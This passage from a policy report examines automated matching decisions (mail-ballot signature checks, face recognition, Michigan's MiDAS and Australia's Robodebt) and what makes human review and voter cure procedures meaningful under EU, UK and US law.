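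*Validating Vote-by-Mail Ballots* (2026), a paper in Political Research Quarterly, focuses on subjectivity. The research found that ballot validation varies widely between jurisdictions, according to Space Coast Daily's *New Research Highlights Challenges in Validating Vote-By-Mail Ballots* (2026). In each of the nine central Washington counties Herndon and colleagues studied, Hispanic voters had higher mismatch rates than White voters, by factors of 2.4 to 4.3, so the gap there can't be explained only by minority voters living in stricter counties. Strictness still mattered a great deal. Yakima County rejected 0.39 percent of ballots from voters with Hispanic surnames, while Adams County rejected 0.70 percent from voters with White surnames and 3.04 percent from voters with Hispanic surnames.

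### What NIST found about faces

Face recognition is the only kind of matching software for which a public agency has measured differences between groups on a large scale. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people, drawn from US police, visa, immigration and border records.

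At a single threshold, many algorithms wrongly matched two strangers 10 to 100 times as often in some groups as in others, while rates of missed matches usually differed by less than a factor of three. With good-quality photographs, false match rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. Women had more false matches than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

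A false match at a passport gate puts at risk the person whose passport an impostor is using, while one in a search for duplicate licences puts the honest applicant at risk. The number of false matches in a search also depends on how many people from each group are in the files. Suppose strangers falsely match once in 100,000 comparisons within one group and once in 10,000 within another, and matches across the groups are rare. In a collection with 500,000 people from each group, a search would wrongly return about 5 people for an applicant from the first group and 50 for one from the second. If the collection instead held 900,000 people from the first group and 100,000 from the second, applicants from both groups would face about 10 false matches.

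Training data probably cause much of the difference. Many algorithms from Chinese developers did not have the high false match rates on East Asian faces that were common in algorithms from other developers. Some of the most accurate search algorithms had little difference between groups, so an algorithm can be accurate and still treat groups similarly. The 2019 figures are old for such a fast-moving technology, but NIST has kept testing new algorithms and publishes false match rates by age, sex and region of birth, so an agency can check the product it plans to buy. An election office can't do the same for signature software, because NIST has no standard test for it, as Herndon points out.

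### Newer references and hidden names

Collecting newer signatures addresses the most likely cause of the age gap without making forgery easier. Some Washington counties have begun asking voters to update the signature on file, but nobody has yet measured the effect. If newer signatures had cut the flag rate for voters aged 18 to 25 from 5.2 percent to 2.2 percent, the rate for the next age group, counties would have raised about 50,000 fewer flags over the ten elections, 13 percent of the total.

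The main objection to asking voters for new signatures is that those who ignore a letter about a rejected ballot will probably ignore one about an old signature, so the requests may help organised voters most and widen the gap in cures. An office could instead save the signature from each accepted envelope, without the voter having to do anything. But it might store a signature written by a spouse or a forger, and the real voter's signature would then fail to match next time. Saving only signatures that voters have confirmed is safer but slower.

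Hiding the printed name costs almost nothing and treats every voter alike, so it raises few legal or moral objections. Herndon cites research on nearly 100 million traffic stops in which Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when police could not easily see a driver's race. The benefit for signatures is probably smaller, because a legible signature reveals the name anyway and Herndon's better-controlled experiment found no average effect. Hiding names would also do nothing about unsettled handwriting or unanswered letters. An office should still do it, but should not expect it to close the gap in rejection rates.

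### Separate thresholds for separate groups

An office could also equalise false rejection rates by setting a more lenient threshold for groups whose genuine signatures fail more often. Suppose, in the two-curve model from the discussion of signature viewers, that the office's cut-off rejects 1 percent of genuine signatures from voters with settled handwriting and lets through 55 percent of forgeries. If young voters' genuine signatures are half a standard deviation less similar to their references, the same cut-off rejects 3.4 percent of them. Relaxing the cut-off for young voters until it rejects only 1 percent of their genuine signatures would let through 73 percent of forgeries in their names, leaving them less protected against impersonation than voters with settled handwriting.

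Whether that exchange is fair depends on which harm is more common. When forgeries are very rare, it probably favours young voters. But it treats two people with equally doubtful signatures differently because of the groups they belong to, and many people would reject that even if it reduced the total harm.

In the United States, a threshold based on race would almost certainly be unlawful. Courts apply their strictest test to government rules that classify people by race, and in 2023 the Supreme Court used that test to strike down race-conscious college admissions. Washington and California also do not record voters' race, so election offices there would have to estimate it. For a quarter of Washington's voters, the estimate by Allard and colleagues gives the most likely group a probability below 83 percent, so many people would get the wrong threshold. Election offices do have voters' ages,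 and courts usually treat rules based on age more leniently. But the Twenty-sixth Amendment forbids states to deny or abridge adult citizens' right to vote because of age, and older voters could argue that a stricter check on their ballots abridges that right.

The existing gaps between groups are harder to challenge in court than a new rule would be. To show that a neutral procedure violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, challengers generally must prove intent to discriminate, not just unequal results. In *Vet Voice Foundation v. Hobbs*, Washington's Supreme Court upheld the state's signature checks but acknowledged the harm of rejections and stressed the need for safeguards.

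A better approach is to vary the threshold with the quality of the reference signatures. A mismatch against one six-year-old signature from a licensing pad is weaker evidence than a mismatch against signatures from five recent envelopes. An office could require a bigger difference before flagging a voter with a poor reference record, or ask that voter for another form of identification. Young voters would benefit most because they have the weakest records, but a 70-year-old with one bad scan would get the same treatment. An impostor could exploit a looser threshold by targeting people with poor records, so asking for identification is safer than accepting more doubtful signatures.

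## What makes a human override meaningful?

A ballot reviewer who disagrees with the software about a signature can usually accept the envelope. Staff at two benefits agencies, one in Michigan and one in Australia, had far less power to correct a computer. Both computers mistakenly treated a person's average wages over a long period as what the person had actually earned each week or fortnight.

### Michigan's fraud findings

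In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, to look for benefit fraud. MiDAS compared people's claims with the quarterly wages their employers reported. If an employer did not break the wages down by week, the software divided them by 13. A worker who earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter and then lost the job would seem to have earned $500 a week all quarter, including the eight weeks on benefits.

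MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*. The software counted the answer "I needed the money" as intentional fraud, even if the claimant denied giving false information. It also found fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people never saw the questions, because MiDAS examined claims up to six years old and kept sending letters to addresses from which earlier mail had been returned. The penalty could be four times the overpayment. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received a demand for $7,095 in benefits and another $28,380 in penalties.

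Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting software decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results.

| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer | 40,195 | 85% |
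| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The widely quoted 93 percent comes from an earlier review of some of the cases, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). None of these percentages is a simple error rate. According to the agency, most claimants whose findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not meant to deceive anyone. Examiners also overturned every finding based on a failure to reply, whether or not the person had committed fraud. Such findings were probably more common among decisions the computer made on its own, which may explain part of the gap between 85 and 44 percent.

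Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, writes that MiDAS accused people without any human involvement. The claimants in the federal case first made a similar allegation, then dropped it and argued that the human checks were cursory. The agency estimated that software alone might have produced only 14.8 percent of the findings, although its review classed 64 percent as resolved by computer. The two counts probably define involvement differently. A staff member could open a case or record that a questionnaire had not come back, and leave the finding to the software. In Cahoo's case, an examiner opened the investigation in May 2014, and the finding of fraud followed a year later because the agency had received no reply.

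Even staff who made the finding themselves applied the same decision rules as the software, so they lacked the authority to reach a different answer from the same facts. They often lacked the facts too, since a quarterly total can't show which weeks somebody worked. By May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reviewed 14,454 of the cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872 of them. According to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), 72 percent of those reversals involved averaged wages. Staff had let the same averaging mistake through in about a third of the cases reviewed.

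The lack of discretion was partly deliberate. A contractor had recommended automation to "reverse the Agency culture" in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh. Some of that hesitation may have been excessive, but it was also the only check on whether a claimant had meant to deceive the agency. Michigan law requires that intent for fraud, and MiDAS could not assess it.

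Claimants also sued in state court, and in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) the Michigan Supreme Court let them seek damages for due process violations. The state settled for $20 million, and a court approved the settlement, which covered about 3,000 people, in January 2024 (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

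### Australia's averaged debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and often spread wages over a whole year. The Department of Human Services compared the income that people on benefits declared with the pay their employers reported to the tax office. Before the scheme, it selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious discrepancies a year. An officer checked each file, contacted the person and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply detailed pay records.

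Robodebt began with a plan for 866,857 reviews, which would have taken 43 years at the old pace. To avoid that work, the department asked people to explain any discrepancy online. If they did not, the software averaged their pay and raised a debt, with a possible 10 percent penalty. The law based benefits on what a person earned each fortnight, so an average could not prove an overpayment.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its overview. Only about 40 percent of people had made contact during the 2015 pilots, so the department had reason to expect to average the income of most people it wrote to. By late January 2017 it had raised debts this way against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those in the online phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the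 heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that "no meaningful human intervention" went into calculating debts and notifying people of them in that phase.

The department still employed officers who knew the benefits rules, but they lacked the evidence and permission to apply them. A whistleblower said that staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence that a person or employer had already supplied, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Luke Baker, who reviewed disputed decisions, told the commission that there was "no rationale" for how the debts arose. His files had previously included an explanation from the debt team, according to Bannister's *'Bizarre' debt notices flagged by Centrelink employees*.

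People with far more power than these officers also had chances to stop the scheme.

| Who | The chance | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers in the Department of Social Services, 2014 | They warned that averaging might not fit the law | The budget proposal did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| Cabinet, 2015 | It had to approve the proposal | Ministers received that incomplete proposal |
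| Responsible ministers, early 2017 | Newspapers and a welfare council reported wrong debts | They defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | The office investigated the scheme | Officials gave a false account of why the 2014 warning no longer applied |
| Tribunal members | They set aside debts because averaging could not prove income | The department corrected those cases and went on averaging |
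| An outside law firm, 2018 | Its draft advice said averaging was not permissible | The department never had the draft finalised or acted on it |

The commission thought that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. It took two Federal Court cases to end the practice in November 2019. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by misleading colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and another by misleading the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people.

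The tribunal members had legal training and the person's evidence, and they could cancel a debt and did. But each ruling bound the department only in that case. The former tribunal member Terry Carney says in The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) that the department never appealed a decision that a robodebt was unenforceable, although it usually appealed quickly when a major policy was at stake. An appeal could have produced a ruling that applied to everyone. The tribunal also did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not cite them.

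### Conditions and hard cases

These failures suggest that a reviewer needs the authority to depart from the output, enough time, access to the underlying evidence, competence, freedom from penalty for disagreeing, and a duty to record reasons. Sterz and colleagues take a more philosophical approach in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) and reach an overlapping list. They think an overseer needs the power to affect the system's results, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. A rule that requires all of these can still be difficult to apply in some cases.

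A reviewer should have the authority to decide a case as well as reject the automated result. The New Daily (2026), in an opinion piece about newer automated assessments in Australia, says that a reviewer there can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. This may help if the error is in a person's data, because someone can correct the data first. If the error is in the rule, the system will repeat it. Somebody must therefore also have the authority to change the rule when many cases fail for the same reason. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the benefits agency identify tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and that staff have a better way to report problems.

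An office can calculate whether its reviewers have enough time. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, states the condition as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of items, *L* the time one item needs and *C* the reviewers' total time. Naito has not fitted this theoretical constraint to any real office, but an office can apply it directly. Using an average for *L* can be misleading, however. Suppose four reviewers, each working 35 hours a week, receive 2,000 flags in a week. They have 4.2 minutes per flag, which seems ample if nine in ten need only two minutes. But if the other 200 flags need an hour each, the reviewers need 260 hours and have only 140. After dealing with the easy cases, they can spend only 24 minutes on each hard one.

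Naito cites evidence that patent examiners whose promotion left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, and weaker ones. Naito is mainly concerned with fields where outsiders can submit as much as they like, whereas a benefits agency chooses how many cases its software flags. The Robodebt department had a workable check at 20,000 cases a year and gave it up by raising the caseload beyond what any check could handle.

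An explanation of the score does not give a reviewer the evidence needed to check it. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, cites experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong. People judged better when they could check a source or notice an inconsistency. The message "reported wages exceed declared income" explains why a claimant was flagged, but the reviewer needs pay records to tell whether the flag is wrong.

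Sometimes the records a reviewer needs are missing. Michigan found it hard to make employers supply weekly figures, and many of Australia's Robodebt debts were years old and involved employers who had closed or were unhelpful. The outcome then depends on who has the burden of proof. Michigan's later review reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer provided a weekly breakdown. Robodebt left the debt in place unless the person disproved it, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. A reviewer with no evidence can't make a meaningful decision under either default, but Michigan's does not count the missing evidence against the person.

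Reviewers need skills suited to the question they are deciding. A face examiner judges whether two photographs show the same person, while a fraud investigator judges what a claimant intended. Both need to know how the software fails, but not to understand its code. A capable reviewer may still be less accurate than the software, as most people were in the face-matching experiments described earlier. Such a reviewer will usually do harm by overruling the software after a second look at the same two faces, but may be right to overrule it on discovering that it compared the wrong photograph or that an applicant has had facial surgery. An office could let reviewers override freely on new facts but ask a colleague to look again when the disagreement is only about resemblance. This limits the first reviewer's authority, and it is justified only if the office has measured the accuracy of both the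 software and its staff.

Few agencies openly punish reviewers for disagreeing with an automated match, but they may do so by accident if they measure staff on completed cases or require a form only for overturned flags. Suppose confirming a flag takes one minute and overturning it takes ten. A reviewer with 200 cases who overturns 30 needs almost eight hours, while one who confirms them all needs three hours and twenty minutes. If both have the same daily target, the careful reviewer looks slow. The simplest remedy is to ask for reasons for both confirming and overturning flags, and to leave overturned cases out of speed targets.

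Reviewers may also worry about their jobs. Carney repeatedly ruled against Robodebt, applied for another term on the tribunal in the same year and did not get one. No public evidence links the rulings to that outcome, and tribunals often replace members. But other members could see what happened without knowing why, so a reviewer's independence depends partly on secure terms and on officials explaining their reappointment decisions.

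Recorded reasons help most when an official reads every file but never disagrees with the software. The official may be diligent and the software nearly always right, or the official may have stopped thinking. The office can't tell which from the number of overrides unless it knows how often the software is wrong. Lumbroso proposes that every important decision state what would have reversed it. The proposal concerns people supervising AI agents, but it suits a ballot office well.

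If an official rejects a signature and writes only "Reviewed, agree", colleagues have no stated reason to check. The official could instead write that the capital letters are constructed differently from those in the single reference record, and that a recent sample with the newer construction would have changed the answer. A colleague can look for such a sample. If the office finds several cases in which one was on file and the official still rejected the signature, the stated reason was not the real one. Lumbroso concedes that someone can invent a condition as easily as any other reason, but this kind of check can expose an invented condition.

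By this standard, an override can be meaningful even if an official never uses it, provided that the evidence in some possible file would have changed the official's decision. The condition also applies to officials who disagree often. Lumbroso describes a study of felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion differently by race when defendants had the same risk score. The state did not require judges to give reasons that others could assess, and researchers found the pattern only when they analysed the totals.

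### Article 22 and the token human

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions for some contracts, for explicit consent, and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. Public agencies will usually depend on the last exception. Germany's administrative procedure law, for instance, permits a fully automated decision only where another law allows it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement, which would rule out deciding whether a signature is genuine.

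The Article 29 Working Party, a body of national data protection authorities, said in guidelines revised in 2018 that human involvement in automated decisions has to be more than a token gesture. An agency therefore cannot avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by hiring somebody to click "confirm". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a computer's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated. If European law had applied in Michigan, the staff who followed MiDAS's decision rules would probably not have counted as human involvement.

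Courts have also considered cases where one organisation produces a score and another makes the decision. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank decided. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges reasoned that under a narrower reading, the credit agency would have no duty to provide the information an applicant needed, and the bank might not have it.

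Splitting the work between a central database and a local office therefore does not remove the protection. A European counterpart to SAVE, the US citizenship check, might count as making the decisions if local officials nearly always followed its results. The ruling leaves open how much independence an official needs. Suppose a reviewer examines the full evidence and agrees with a highly accurate system 99 times in 100. The office would follow the system almost as often as the bank followed the score, but because the reviewer had checked the evidence, and only the reviewer's records could show that to a court.

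Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. This puts the guidelines' idea into statute but leaves regulators and courts to decide what counts as meaningful.

### The AI Act and confirmation by two people

Unlike the GDPR rule, which concerns the decision, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act concerns the design of the system. It requires developers of high-risk AI to build systems that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires the organisations using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The table compares these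 texts with the conditions above.

| Condition | GDPR guidelines | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Required | Required |
| Time | Not mentioned | Covered at most by "support" |
| Underlying evidence | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Overseer must be able to interpret the output |
| Competence | Required | Required, with training |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
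| Recorded reasons | Organisation should document how far people are involved | No general duty to record a reviewer's reasons |

Time and freedom from penalty are the conditions that demand the most from an agency, and neither text specifies them. Naito points out that Article 14 presumes reviewers have the capacity to scrutinise what they approve.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically by comparing their faces with a database. Nobody may act on such an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not cover one-to-one verification of a claimed identity. It is less clear whether the rule covers a search for duplicate licence holders, because the applicant supplies the photograph. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum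 authorities, which are the most likely to use remote biometric identification, can also be exempt where the rule is deemed disproportionate under EU or national law.

The value of two confirmations depends on the reviewers making them separately, because a second reviewer who knows the first answer may adopt it. This may have happened when the FBI checked Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint. The Act's preamble says it may be enough for the system to log the separate checks automatically. A log can show that two people recorded confirmations at different times, but not that the second was unaware of the first answer.

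These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, including biometrics, public benefits and migration. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 moved that date to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review (2026).

Robodebt would probably have escaped Article 14 even without the delay. The lawyer Raymond Sun observes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* that the scheme was not technically an AI system. The Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, and dividing a salary by 26 is such a rule. MiDAS's decision rules would probably fall outside the Act too. Article 22 of the GDPR has no such limit, so it also covers crude software.

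### Federal rules in the United States

The main federal rules are in memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025 to replace stricter-sounding rules from the Biden administration. Under the memorandum, a system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. A system can qualify whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the rules by adding a reviewer. Like the SCHUFA ruling, this definition depends on how much weight the output carries.

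The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their likely effects, monitor performance, train operators and provide human oversight that suits the use. People affected should have access to human review and an appeal where appropriate. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements and must stop using systems that do not comply, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum does not set a minimum review time per case or a standard for independence.

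These rules bind federal agencies, so they would not have applied to Michigan's unemployment system and do not apply to a county that checks signatures. Like the EU's Act, they exclude software that only follows rules people wrote. State law and the constitutional right to due process therefore matter more for most of the match decisions in this report, and both protect people mainly through notice and a hearing.

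### Green's objection to oversight mandates

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examines 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and others require human input to be meaningful. Green argues that all of them assume people can recognise and correct bad outputs, while experiments show that people mostly can't. Oversight therefore gives little protection, but it reassures the public and makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system that it would otherwise have to defend on its merits. When something goes wrong, the front-line official takes the blame. Naito cites Madeleine Elish's term for a person in that position, a "moral crumple zone".

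Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to show that using an algorithm for the decision is appropriate at all, and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then examine the case and approve or reject it before the agency started using the algorithm.

Robodebt supports the claim about legitimacy. The Ombudsman's 2017 report found that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available to it. Ministers and officials then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful, including to a Senate committee that had criticised the scheme. This inadequate check did more damage than no check would have, because the department could use it to answer its critics.

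But the same episode is a problem for Green's remedy. The Ombudsman and the Cabinet were institutional overseers, and officials misled both. Overseers in a public approval process would need what a clerk needs, above all the underlying evidence. Green's procedure would have helped only if it had forced the department to publish its averaging rule and the 2014 legal warning. The Royal Commission's recommendations partly address this. They include making business rules and algorithms available to independent experts and setting up a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations outright or in principle, but The New Daily said in 2026 that nothing had changed on the legal framework for automation or the audit body. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, considers the reforms better at protecting individuals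 than at removing the structural causes of such schemes.

Green's critics can also say that the evidence of human failure is narrower than the conclusion. The experiments mostly tested laypeople on quick visual comparisons, with an accurate machine and no new information. Tribunal members reviewing a robodebt had the person's own evidence and time to hear the case, and several reached the right legal answer years before the department did. In Michigan, the agency later reversed far fewer findings when an investigator had been involved, although investigators may have received different cases. People seem much more useful when they can get information the computer lacks.

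Another reply is that correcting errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, lists other roles, such as giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A woman accused of fraud may reasonably want somebody to listen to her even if the listener is no more accurate than the software. This is a fair point about what people are owed, but it does not justify offering human review as the answer to a high error rate, which is the practice Green criticizes.

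Both sides could accept a rule that human review counts as a safeguard only if an agency has evidence that it works, but they would still disagree about what to do when the evidence is poor. Supporters of mandates would try to fix the review with more time or better records, while Green would ask whether the agency should use the system at all. The right response depends on the source of the error. More time might fix a review of blurred signatures, but it would not have fixed the reviews in MiDAS or Robodebt, because reviewers would have needed pay records that the agencies did not hold. For Robodebt, they would have needed these records for hundreds of thousands of people. A test on a few hundred files with complete payslips would have shown, before either system launched, that averaging produced false debts.

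## What do notice and a chance to correct add?

Cure adds a second check that uses the voter's own knowledge of whether they signed the envelope. Even a reviewer with full authority and plenty of time knows only what is in the file.

### How a voter cures a ballot

Washington counties mail a notice within 24 hours of deciding to challenge a ballot, according to *Understanding Trends in Challenged and Rejected Mailed Ballots in Washington State* (Allard, Wright and colleagues, 2026). The voter can respond in person, with witnesses or by returning a signature form, and has until the day before the county certifies the results. Staff compare the signature on the form with the one on the envelope. Counties must also try to phone the voter three days before certification, and many call sooner and more than once.

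The deadline gives voters less time than it seems to. Suppose a voter drops off a ballot on the last evening of a primary, which the county certifies two weeks later. If staff reach the envelope on the fourth day, mail the notice on the fifth, and the letter arrives on the eighth, the voter has five days to respond. A voter who returned the ballot two weeks early could have almost three weeks more. Scott Allard told Cascade PBS (2023) that rejection rates were lower in 2020 partly because ballots came in earlier, leaving more time to fix signatures.

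Since 2023, Washington voters have also been able to sign up for text alerts sent when the office receives, accepts or challenges their ballot. These alerts can reveal a false acceptance as well as a false rejection. A voter who learns that the office has received a ballot they never sent can report it before staff separate the ballot from its envelope.

The names of voters with challenged ballots are public, so campaigns and community groups can contact them too. Campaigns have the most reason to help their own supporters, so this outreach does not replace the county's.

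Only 29 states and the District of Columbia had a process for fixing, or "curing", signature problems in the November 2020 election, according to the Stanford-MIT Healthy Elections Project. New York's process was a pandemic measure for that election alone.

### What a cure rate measures

Washington's cure rate was about 60 percent over the ten elections from 2020 to 2024, ranging from 49.1 percent in the 2024 general election to 68.9 percent in that year's primary (Allard, Grumbach and colleagues, *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State*, 2026). A 2025 report by Allard and colleagues, which has slightly different totals, separates the ballots that voters cured after a notice from those that second reviewers cleared without one. The table gives both as percentages of all challenged ballots.

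| Year | Primary, cured by voter | Primary, cleared by reviewer | General, cured by voter | General, cleared by reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 44.7 | 10.4 | 49.0 | 11.5 |
| 2021 | 45.6 | 15.8 | 41.8 | 19.3 |
| 2022 | 42.1 | 17.5 | 40.0 | 15.3 |
| 2023 | 40.9 | 22.3 | 42.6 | 21.9 |
| 2024 | 48.2 | 18.9 | 39.0 | 10.0 |

The overall cure rate fell by about 15 points between the 2023 and 2024 general elections, mostly because second reviewers cleared a much smaller share of ballots. Between the 2020 and 2024 general elections it fell by 11.5 points, almost entirely because fewer voters cured their ballots.

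Allard and colleagues suggest that some voters don't bother to cure a ballot once they think the result is known. The general elections of 2020 and 2024 fit this explanation. News organisations took four days to call the presidential race in 2020, but called it by the next morning in 2024. The researchers also suggest that close races bring more outreach about curing. Washington's 2024 primary had the highest voter cure rate of the five primaries, and a recount in its race for state lands commissioner left second and third place 49 votes apart. These are only a few elections, and they differed in many other ways.

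### How many challenges were wrong?

The number of cures is a lower bound on the number of genuine signatures that counties challenged. Washington counties made 283,605 challenges for mismatched signatures over the ten elections. Multiplying the published rejection rates by the number of ballots cast gives about 121,000 final rejections for mismatch.

Voters cured about 162,000 ballots after a notice, but some of these had no signature. Counties challenged 92,533 unsigned ballots and rejected about 38,000 of them, so voters cured at most 55,000 ballots for missing signatures. The remaining cures, at least 107,000, must have been for supposed mismatches.

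| What happened to the mismatch challenges | Ballots | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A second reviewer cleared the ballot | about 55,000 | 19% |
| The voter responded and the county accepted the ballot | about 107,000 | 38% |
| The county rejected the ballot | about 121,000 | 43% |

Counting only voters who responded, at least 38 percent of the mismatch challenges were wrong, meaning that the signature was genuine. If the second reviewers were also right, the figure rises to 57 percent. A careful reviewer might still reasonably have questioned a genuine signature.

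The 38 percent bound assumes that the right person responded. A husband who signed his wife's envelope could also open the county's letter and sign the form, and his two signatures would match. Voters who cure in person provide stronger evidence. The bound also assumes that staff judged the returned forms correctly. Rounding in the published rates could move it by about half a percentage point.

The true share of wrong challenges is probably much higher than 38 percent, because many genuine voters never respond. Unsigned envelopes give a rough idea of how many. Nearly all of them presumably came from the right voters, since few forgers would leave the signature line blank, yet only 59 percent of those ballots were cured. Among mismatches that a second reviewer did not clear, voters cured 47 percent.

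If genuine voters in both groups were equally likely to respond, about four-fifths of those remaining mismatches came from genuine voters. Including the ballots that second reviewers cleared, about 83 percent of all mismatch challenges were wrong. That figure may be too low, because young voters account for more of the mismatches and are less likely to respond to a notice.

A failure to respond is very weak evidence of forgery. Suppose one in 100 voters who receive a notice had their signature forged, and none of those ballots is cured. If 41 percent of the genuine voters also fail to cure, the same rate as for unsigned ballots, the chance that an uncured ballot is forged is only 2.4 percent. Counties that reject these ballots are applying a rule that the voter must resolve any doubt about the signature.

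### The due process test

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. Judges usually decide how much procedure this requires by applying the test from the Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge*. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, how much additional procedure would reduce that risk, and the burden on the government.

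The Court ruled that the government did not owe George Eldridge a hearing before ending his disability benefits. It considered the medical reports behind such decisions fairly reliable, and Eldridge could recover the money if he won later. Signature comparisons are less reliable, and a voter can't recover a lost vote after the election.

Washington's figures show how the test might apply to ballots. Counties were wrong in at least 38 percent of mismatch challenges, so the risk of error is high. In nearly half of the mismatch cases still open after a second review, the ballot was counted because the voter responded, so notice has considerable value. If each of those cases took 15 minutes of staff time, staff would spend about half an hour per ballot saved.

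New Hampshire gave voters no notice or chance to correct mismatched signatures on absentee ballots. The local officials who compared the signatures, called moderators, had no training in handwriting and no standard for telling ordinary variation from forgery. Their decisions were final. They rejected 275 ballots this way in the 2016 general election. One belonged to Mary Saucedo, a legally blind 94-year-old whose husband had helped her complete the ballot, according to the ACLU of New Hampshire's *Saucedo et al. v. New Hampshire*.

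Saucedo and two other voters sued, and in August 2018 the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire ruled that the law violated due process. The opinion, *Saucedo v. Gardner*, begins with reasons a person's signature can vary, including age, disability, medication and stress. A moderator can't see most of these by looking at two signatures, but could learn about them from a phone call. Contacting 275 voters across a state is also a light burden, although moderators who find a problem on election day have little time to do it.

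### The Texas case

In Texas in 2020, local boards compared the signature on the ballot envelope with the one on the voter's application, and could also consult signatures from the previous six years. They had until ten days after the election to tell voters about a rejection, and the law gave voters no way to contest it. But the state already let voters who forgot to sign the envelope, a closely related problem, correct the mistake, as the trial judge observed in *Richardson v. Texas Secretary of State*.

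The trial judge applied the *Mathews* test and ordered the Secretary of State to make local officials either adopt new notice procedures or stop rejecting ballots for mismatched signatures. In October 2020, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, suspended the order. In *Richardson v. Texas Secretary of State*, Judge Smith (2020) reasoned that voting is a fundamental right but probably not "liberty" or "property" protected by procedural due process. A claim to vote by mail seemed even weaker to him, because the Constitution does not require states to offer mail voting.

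Judge Smith also thought the *Anderson–Burdick* test, which the Supreme Court developed for election laws, should apply instead of *Mathews*. Under that test, a reasonable and nondiscriminatory rule usually stands if it serves an important state interest, such as preventing fraud. Smith argued that *Mathews* would draw judges into comparing the merits of voting systems, which is a job for legislatures.

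| | New Hampshire trial court, 2018 | Fifth Circuit, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Does procedural due process protect a mail vote? | Yes | Probably not |
| Test | *Mathews* | *Anderson–Burdick* |
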